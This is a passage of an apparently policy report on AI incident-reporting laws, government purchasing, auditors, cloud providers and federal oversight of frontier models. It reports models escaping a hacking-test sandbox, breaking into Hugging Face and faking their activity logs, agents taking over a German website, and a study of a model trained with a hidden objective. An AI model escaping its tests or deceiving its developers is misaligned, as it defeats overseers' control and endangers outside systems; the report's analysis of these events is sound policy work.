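| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
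| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report by the office | No automatic publication |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
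| Reports so far | No public count | Duty not yet in force | No public count |

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The National Law Review summarises it as covering theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis defines as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A developer has to report an incident in which nobody was hurt only if a model deceived the developer to get around its safety controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it pointed to a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

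Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. A state schedule of official reports lists the first yearly summary as due on January 1, 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported.

### The hack that nobody had to report

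In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face. The incident was an early test of SB 53, but a state emergency official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

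KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the exclusion for safety tests and the requirement that somebody be hurt. The law could be read differently than the state reads it. Independent investigators found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it's debatable whether the exclusion covers deception that nobody was testing for. Regulators would still have had to decide that the deception pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

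The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and because OpenAI later worked out that its models were responsible and chose to admit it. OpenAI also let in outside investigators, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a separate incident in May, the takeover of a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the takeover, and SB 53 hadn't required it to.

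The EU's definition would probably cover more incidents of this kind. Its voluntary code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, although officials might disagree about what counts as serious.

OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) regards SB 53 as a critical first step but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

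### Designing a better reporting law

Kesari's results suggest that AI incident reports should go to a regulator, as they do under all three laws in the table. The regulator needs staff who can understand the reports and the power to act on them. Cloud companies and other developers may be able to play the role that credit agencies play after a data breach. They could block an attack or look for the same fault in their own systems, but only if the regulator warns them quickly instead of waiting for a yearly summary.

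A standard format would make AI incident reports easier to compare. Since 2016, California has required breach notices to use set headings, such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do." SB 53 requires reports to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't require developers to report which safeguards failed, how they found out, or how long that took, although other companies would learn the most from those details.

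Reports should also cover near misses, such as a model that escapes from a test but is caught before it harms anyone. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches doesn't rule this out, because those notices went to ordinary customers. A regulator with enough staff can sort through minor reports without alarming the public.

Near misses will stay hidden if admitting them is too expensive. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost business once it became public. A developer that cares only about money will report it if that costs less than the expected cost of staying silent. The table gives the chance of discovery by outsiders at which reporting becomes the cheaper choice:

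| Rule | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine for concealment | 99% |
| $1.5 billion fine for concealment | 6% |
| $1 million fine, but an incident the developer reports itself costs it only $10 million | 10% |

California's penalty would do little by itself to persuade a developer to report an incident, but either a much larger fine or protection for developers that come forward could change that decision. However, a large fine for hiding known incidents gives a developer no reason to look for unknown ones, and may discourage it from looking. Protection would make finding an incident less damaging to the developer.

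American aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes. Pilots can file reports with a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. If that is true, liability law needs lawsuits like this one to make developers careful. But another developer might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off investigating less thoroughly. A sensible compromise would protect incident reports and reduce the penalties for near misses, while leaving victims free to sue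 for actual harm.

Employees can report incidents that their company doesn't disclose. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who came across a problem might not be covered. Members of the public can also file reports through the state's Cal OES portal, which matters because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

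### What AI reporting can't copy

Researchers could measure the effect of breach laws because Americans reported about 240,000 identity thefts in an average year between 2002 and 2009, spread over 50 states. Serious AI incidents come from a handful of developers. If a regulator received 20 reports a year, a 6 percent reduction would be about one report, while chance alone would often move the total by four or five.

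A rise in reported incidents wouldn't prove that a law had failed, either. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of oil transfers in which 10 percent more monitoring by the US Coast Guard cut the volume of oil spilled by 3.1 percent but raised the number of recorded spills by 2.1 percent. Inspectors were finding small spills they would once have missed. A good AI reporting law would probably also raise the number of recorded incidents at first.

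The right to know is also less useful against the worst dangers. Someone whose data is stolen can freeze their credit, and a company can change passwords that an AI agent has stolen. But people can do little to protect themselves from an engineered virus that is already spreading.

States improved their breach notification laws over almost 20 years by seeing how companies avoided the first ones and closing the gaps. No single breach was bad enough to keep them from trying again, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to revise the rules. Near misses can give warning only of dangers that cause smaller accidents first. A model that escapes from its tests may do so several times before it causes a disaster, but if a criminal gets a model's help with a biological weapon, the developer may have nothing to report until the weapon works.

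## Can government purchasing raise safety standards?

A government can add a safety requirement to its next contract much faster than it can pass a disclosure law, because the requirement doesn't need a new statute. The requirement helps only if suppliers would rather meet it than lose the sale.

### How one buyer can change a product

Much of the cost of secure software is fixed. Suppose that building a program securely costs an extra $20 million that no private customer would pay. If a government contract requires secure development and brings in $30 million of profit, the supplier will do the work, and its other customers will get the safer program too. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* describes the idea of "Secure-by-Demand", which holds that without such demand, suppliers build "just-enough security to make the sale".

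A purchasing requirement can raise safety standards only if the government's business is worth more to the supplier than meeting the requirement costs. Officials also have to be able to check compliance, or a supplier can promise to comply without doing so. And they have to be willing to switch suppliers, which is hard for an agency whose whole staff uses one company's email.

Other customers gain nothing if the supplier makes a separate version for the government. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies.

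A government has more reason than most customers to care about harm to outsiders, since it answers to voters and pays for emergencies. But the agency that signs the contract may care mainly about its own data and work.

### The rise and fall of software attestations

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds, and several federal agencies installed it. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which set out to make secure development a condition of selling software to the government.

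In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to have each supplier sign an *attestation* that it followed certain practices recommended by NIST. Suppliers had to state, for example, that they protected the systems they used to write software and checked their code for vulnerabilities. A second memo in June 2023 extended the deadlines, and the standard form came out in March 2024.

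The government mostly accepted suppliers' attestations without checking them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered officials to start checking them and to write the requirement into federal purchasing regulations. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. Many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked attestations altogether, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

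They were right, as Russell Vought, the budget office's director, rescinded both memos on January 23, 2026. In the replacement, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), he called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form or for a *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components, but they no longer have to.

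Steve Lipner, who heads the software security group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements, and complained mainly that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. If he was right, attestation was not much of a burden for good suppliers, but it also did little to change how they worked. Any improvement would have had to come from weaker suppliers, whose attestations were the least reliable.

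The new policy also makes it harder for suppliers to satisfy every customer by meeting a single requirement. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) warns that replacing a standard process with ad hoc requests is likely to create uncertainty for suppliers. A company might redesign its software for the whole federal government but not for one small agency.

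No study seems to have measured whether attestations made software safer. Agencies collected them for less than two years before the policy changed, and the forms recorded what suppliers did, not how often hackers succeeded. Moore explains that security rules usually regulate effort because nobody can measure security directly the way they can measure pollution.

Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections such as firewalls and prompt updates. The government says that organisations with these protections make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. But careful organisations are more likely to get a certificate, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of the difference.

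### Cloud services and FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, has vetted cloud services for US federal agencies since 2011. An assessor checks a service against a long list of security controls. Once one agency has authorised the service, others can reuse the review. The assessment is a stronger check than a signed form, although the cloud company usually pays the assessor.

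Agencies haven't always followed the rules themselves. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed used some cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation.

Authorisation doesn't guarantee good security, either. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email and read the messages of senior American officials. A federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The government kept buying from Microsoft because moving so many employees to another system would have been slow and expensive.

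The State Department had discovered the break-in because it paid extra for detailed activity logs. Officials then pressed Microsoft to provide more of these logs at no extra charge, and it agreed, which helped other customers too. A large buyer can therefore get a product improved without switching suppliers, though in this case the improvement came only after an embarrassing breach.

### Making false promises expensive

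A company that lies about its security to win government business may have to pay under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money. In October 2021, the Justice Department began a campaign to use the law against poor cybersecurity, although it had already settled at least one such case.

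| Year | Company | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cisco | $8.6 million | It sold video surveillance software with known security flaws |
| 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with security rules |
| 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | A system for work on 29 military contracts lacked required protections |
| 2025 | Illumina | $9.8 million | It sold gene-sequencing machines with poor software security |

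The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The former Aerojet security manager who brought the case received $2.6 million.

In the Illumina case, the government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had hacked the machines. The law can therefore punish carelessness before it does any damage.

Settlements of this size are a weak deterrent. If a company had a 10 percent chance of getting caught and would then pay $9 million, lying would cost it an average of $900,000, less than many security programmes cost. But on a $100 million contract, a court that counted the whole price as the government's loss could award $300 million.

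Rewards for reporting false certifications could be useful in AI. Suppose a contract required a developer to certify that it ran hacking tests only on isolated machines. An engineer who knew the company skipped this precaution could report it for a reward, even if no model had yet escaped.

### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Federal AI contracts don't seem to contain a requirement like that. In an April 2025 memo, M-25-22, the budget office told agencies to protect government data, avoid depending on one supplier and favour American AI. A companion memo requires testing and human oversight when an agency uses AI for important decisions, such as who gets a benefit. A third memo, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

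In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concludes that the clause would have overridden suppliers' safety policies.

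The draft also put responsibility on companies that could do little about the risk. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though the developer is the least-cost avoider and the company uses the model under standard terms that it can't negotiate.

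Contractors objected to other parts of the draft. *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), by CGP, an association of government suppliers, criticised a ban on AI components from non-American companies and asked GSA to exempt AI that plays only a minor part in the work.

GSA proposed a new version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA retreated from the sweeping licence, protected suppliers' trade secrets and gave suppliers a chance to fix problems before losing a contract. The clause's new title refers to safeguarding data in language models, a much narrower aim than preventing a catastrophe.

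European public buyers can use voluntary model clauses that follow the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including rules on risk management and human oversight. British guidance suggests that buyers ask suppliers how they use AI. None of these American, European or British purchasing rules appears to make a sale depend on how well a developer guards against severe harm to the public. Government experts test some frontier models before release, but this testing is separate from decisions about what to buy.

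### How much of developers' revenue comes from government?

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same limit. That is at most $100 million a year for each company. This would be about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which the company put at about $14 billion in February 2026, and 0.03 percent of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company had in 2024.

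Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government their models for $1. They presumably hoped for later sales, goodwill or the prestige of a government customer. Those hopes give officials some influence, but far less than a large budget would.

The contracts are big enough to pay for cheap precautions. Isolating test machines might cost a developer a few million dollars, a reasonable price for winning a $100 million contract. But if a requirement cost $250 million a year, as the best precautions did in the earlier example of a $50 billion accident, a developer that cared only about profit would give up the contract.

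The government has more influence through the companies that supply it. Anthropic feared that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is at least 20 times the maximum annual revenue from the Pentagon agreement.

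### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the government used this influence against a developer's limits on its own product. Anthropic's contracts had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

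Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

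Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use an emergency law to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

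In March, the Pentagon issued formal designations under two different laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts:

| | Defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
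| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military has to know whether its tools will work. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had blocked government tasks more than once. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left officials unsure that it would perform as needed. Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

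In California, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. After delivering a model, the company couldn't change it, shut it down or see how the Pentagon used it. The Pentagon could also test each new model before using it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. One group of refusals occurred because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

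Lin also pointed out that the government kept negotiating after the designation. On March 4, a senior Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to see why officials would want a deal with a company they believed might sabotage their systems, unless they thought a new contract would reduce the danger.

The two courts ruled under different laws, so their rulings don't directly contradict each other. The government made the same point in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts read the government's motives very differently. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed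 panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins, the government could still demand fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Lin agreed. The legal dispute is over the additional punishment. Simply refusing to buy can also be effective if a competitor is willing to sell. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to staff, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

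The people most at risk from surveillance or a mistaken attack have no part in these negotiations, and both the buyer and the seller can gain from a contract that leaves those people less protected. This does not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise, since a restriction that stops a weapon from working could also lead to deaths.

The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, so it is only indirect evidence about developers' spending on testing or security. But it could affect what developers are willing to reveal. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. A developer might also keep quiet about tasks its model is unfit for.

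A future government could use the same power to demand more safety. The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" might tamper with a product, and that person could be a hacker who alters a poorly protected model. Officials might be able to exclude a developer with weak security from federal contracts, including work for other suppliers. Even a company that didn't need the government's own business might then spend a lot to protect its models.

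## Can auditors, cloud providers or regulators check what buyers cannot see?

A government that wanted to stop buying from careless AI developers would first have to identify them. A used-car buyer with the same problem can pay an independent mechanic to inspect the car. Computer security has used certificates and seals for this purpose since the 1980s, but their record is discouraging.

### Seals and certificates that failed

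TRUSTe, a non-profit founded in 1996, sold websites a seal meant to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports a long-standing complaint that the seal cost up to $7,000 a year and required a privacy policy, but not necessarily a good one.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spyware and junk email. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with the seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

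The seal presumably didn't make any site worse. Edelman blames adverse selection, because lax checks let in the sites that most needed to look honest. Suppose the seal costs $7,000 a year. A well-known shop would gain only $5,000 from displaying it, since customers already trust the shop, while a dubious site would gain $10,000, so only the dubious site applies. If applicants pay even if rejected, the certifier would have to reject at least 30 percent of dubious sites to deter them from applying.

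TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman was also on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which wasn't mainly measuring privacy. But in 2014, TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in Edelman's data, so careful checking seems to help.

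Card terminals in British shops failed for a different reason. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the Ingenico i3300, which had passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. The terminal was supposed to detect or resist any device that recorded customers' PINs. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paper clip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device.

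Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses and pays the testing laboratory, so it has a reason to pick a lenient one. Governments are supposed to prevent this by issuing the certificates themselves and revoking the licences of bad laboratories. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained of losing business. For the i3300 card terminal, the British banks' trade body ran its own version of the scheme, which left out the government approval step. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated it. After they published their attack, the University of Cambridge reported that none of the terminals they had examined would be withdrawn.

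Even a strict security test can miss a serious flaw if it doesn't cover the whole system. Banks kept cryptographic keys in the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that earned the highest grade under an American government standard. Testers had examined its protective mesh and its sensors for heat and X-rays, but not the banking software that ran on it. A flaw in that software let an attacker extract the keys without opening the case.

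An AI audit could have the same gap. Testing only the model would not have revealed the wrongly connected machines behind the break-ins of 2026. Murdoch and colleagues cite a 1970 report for the US Defense Department that recommended inspecting each installation of a system as well as its design, and repeating the inspections from time to time. An AI auditor would similarly need to examine the developer's computers and working practices, and do so again when the model changed.

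### Companies in the middle

Varian proposed early on making network operators responsible for hijacked home computers. The best evidence on what such intermediaries can do has since come from internet providers. In 2010, Michel van Eeten and colleagues found that the networks of 50 providers contained about half of the world's infected computers, so a few companies could have done much of the cleanup.

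In 2019, Orçun Çetin and colleagues published a randomised trial with 220 customers of one internet provider. Their cameras or other devices were infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks devices to attack websites. The provider cut one group off from most of the internet until they had dealt with the infection, only emailed a second group, and told a third nothing. Within two weeks, 92 percent of the customers it had cut off were rid of Mirai. Emailing customers made no measurable difference compared with telling them nothing.

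Between 58 and 74 percent of infections also disappeared in the groups that received no warning. Cutting customers off therefore removed roughly 70 to 80 percent of the infections that would otherwise have remained.

Gentler methods have a worse record. Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Hadi Asghari and colleagues found in 2015 that these had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker, a widespread worm, disappeared. Providers have little reason to disconnect infected customers on a large scale, because those customers call the helpline or leave, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

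In AI, cloud companies and chip suppliers are in the most similar position. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for a month. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer using that many. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records of large training runs, check who is behind them, and cut off customers who break the rules.

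A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but usually not what the resulting model can do or how carefully the developer tested it. A developer could also divide its work among several suppliers or build its own data centres. An AI agent needs far fewer chips to carry out an attack than its developer needed to train it, so the attack would be much harder to notice than the training.

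Several of these suppliers also own or fund the developers they would be checking. Google builds frontier models, designs chips, sells cloud computing and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. Nvidia has invested in developers that buy its chips. A cloud company that suspended a frontier developer could lose billions of dollars in fees and damage its own investment, far more than the one subscription an internet provider risks by cutting off a household.

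Other intermediaries could help with narrower problems. Hugging Face could refuse to host a dangerous open model, although people might still find copies elsewhere. Online marketplaces where businesses rent models could ask for test results before listing one. Payment firms are better placed to act against criminals than against developers. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues found in 2011 that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, software and fake luxury goods that spammers advertised. Criminals who sell access to stolen AI models might also depend on a few banks.

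Most of these companies could interrupt a service more easily than they could judge whether it was safe, so they would need someone else to tell them when to act.

### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed having government-licensed private companies regulate AI developers. In what they call a regulatory market, the government sets a goal, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Private regulators work out how to meet it and compete for developers' business. Every developer has to hire a regulator but can choose which one. The government can take away a regulator's licence if its clients miss the goal.

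A private regulator could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and it would profit from inventing better or cheaper tests. But developers might choose the most lenient one. Suppose a strict regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding a fault that delays a model's release, a lenient one has a 5 percent chance, and the delay would cost the developer $500 million. Choosing the lenient regulator saves the developer $125 million on average, probably far more than the audit would cost.

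Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that relies on private evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators would know that the developer could still replace them the following year.

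An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a better arrangement. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

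A government could easily charge AI developers a levy and assign their auditors. Checking the auditors' work would be harder. An inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring the chimney's smoke again, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. The same problem weakens Hadfield and Clark's proposal, since a government can't wait for a disaster to learn which regulators were too lenient.

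One possible solution is to plant faults for auditors to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. This result is a reason to give auditors access to a model's weights and training data. A government could use similar exercises to test auditors before licensing them, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

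Such exercises could also help decide how to pay auditors. Paolo Bova and colleagues found in a 2023 model that rewarding private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire, because AI companies adjust to how hard the regulators look. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the regulators miss something they should have caught.

Auditors also need agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a blueprint for federal AI rules because its audits and tests for severe risks relied on methods that don't exist yet. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies that signed the White House Accord have still agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with no date for finishing the audits.

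### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

An auditor hired under a voluntary agreement can report a problem but may have no power to make the developer fix it. Ex ante regulation provides that power. Moore considers it most suitable in cases where an accident would be extremely expensive to clean up, as in nuclear power. Those cases ought to include cyberattacks on electricity grids and other critical infrastructure, but governments have mostly asked the companies that run this infrastructure to cooperate voluntarily. Officials didn't know exactly which protections to require, and they didn't want to pay for them.

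Finance and health care have binding security rules. Like purchasing requirements, these rules regulate effort because security itself is hard to measure. They mostly set out procedures and rarely require a particular technology. An AI rule would probably also require a procedure, such as isolating test machines.

A legal minimum is especially useful when everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. In the earlier weakest-link example, a minimum of 1.46 units of effort would raise the chance of success from 50 to 77 percent. If the minimum were above about 1.6 units, C, the developer that found safety most expensive, would lose money by complying and would do better to close down.

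When risks add up instead, a minimum standard can backfire if careful developers relax. Suppose two developers each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe and a third has a 5 percent chance. The table gives the total risk under two possible limits:

| Highest yearly risk the rules allow each developer | Total risk if careful developers stay at 0.1% | Total risk if they relax to the limit |
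|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.2% | Not applicable |
| 3% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

If every developer relaxed to the limit, any limit above about 1.8 percent would make the public less safe than having no rule. Careful developers might relax if customers and courts treated compliance as proof of adequate care. They would be less likely to relax if they could still be sued for accidents, which is a reason to keep liability alongside regulation.

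Rules can also become outdated. In 2003, NIST published advice that led many organisations to require passwords with a mixture of characters and make people change them regularly. People responded with predictable changes, such as adding 1 to a number at the end. NIST did not drop the advice until 2017. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a detailed rule about testing could be out of date before it took effect.

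Another danger is *regulatory capture*, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. Moore thinks the risk is high in computer security because officials often depend on experts from industry. Established companies can also afford expensive rules better than new competitors can, which Moore sees as one reason dominant firms have called for AI regulation. According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tied its coverage to spending on AI research and development so that smaller companies would escape the burden. But this doesn't stop the largest developers from influencing the rules that apply to them.

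### American oversight in late 2026

The United States has no law requiring federal approval of frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new ones, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Under the order, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

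The reviews soon became less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

This system can act quickly, which helps when models change so fast. But in early November the government was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Without published standards, developers can't tell in advance what safety work would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

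Three proposals in Congress would provide a legal basis for federal oversight. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
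| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, large developers would have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A developer counted as large if it had $50 million in revenue and spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage,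 in a single incident.

The SAFE AI Act differs most from the arrangement that failed with the card terminals, because the developer wouldn't choose or pay its tester. It would also let evaluators test models before a company used them internally, which matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. But government evaluators would have to be as skilled as the engineers they checked, and might grow too close to them after months in the same offices.

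The draft is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how many resources go into new models. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let the center ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of the AI race, a shared limit of this kind reduced the danger much more than a requirement to spend more on safety.

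Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which developers might release several generations of models, but the commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost at once. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised that the law would be able to adapt as the technology changed and described it as a floor that states could build on.

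### Anthropic's draft and its critics

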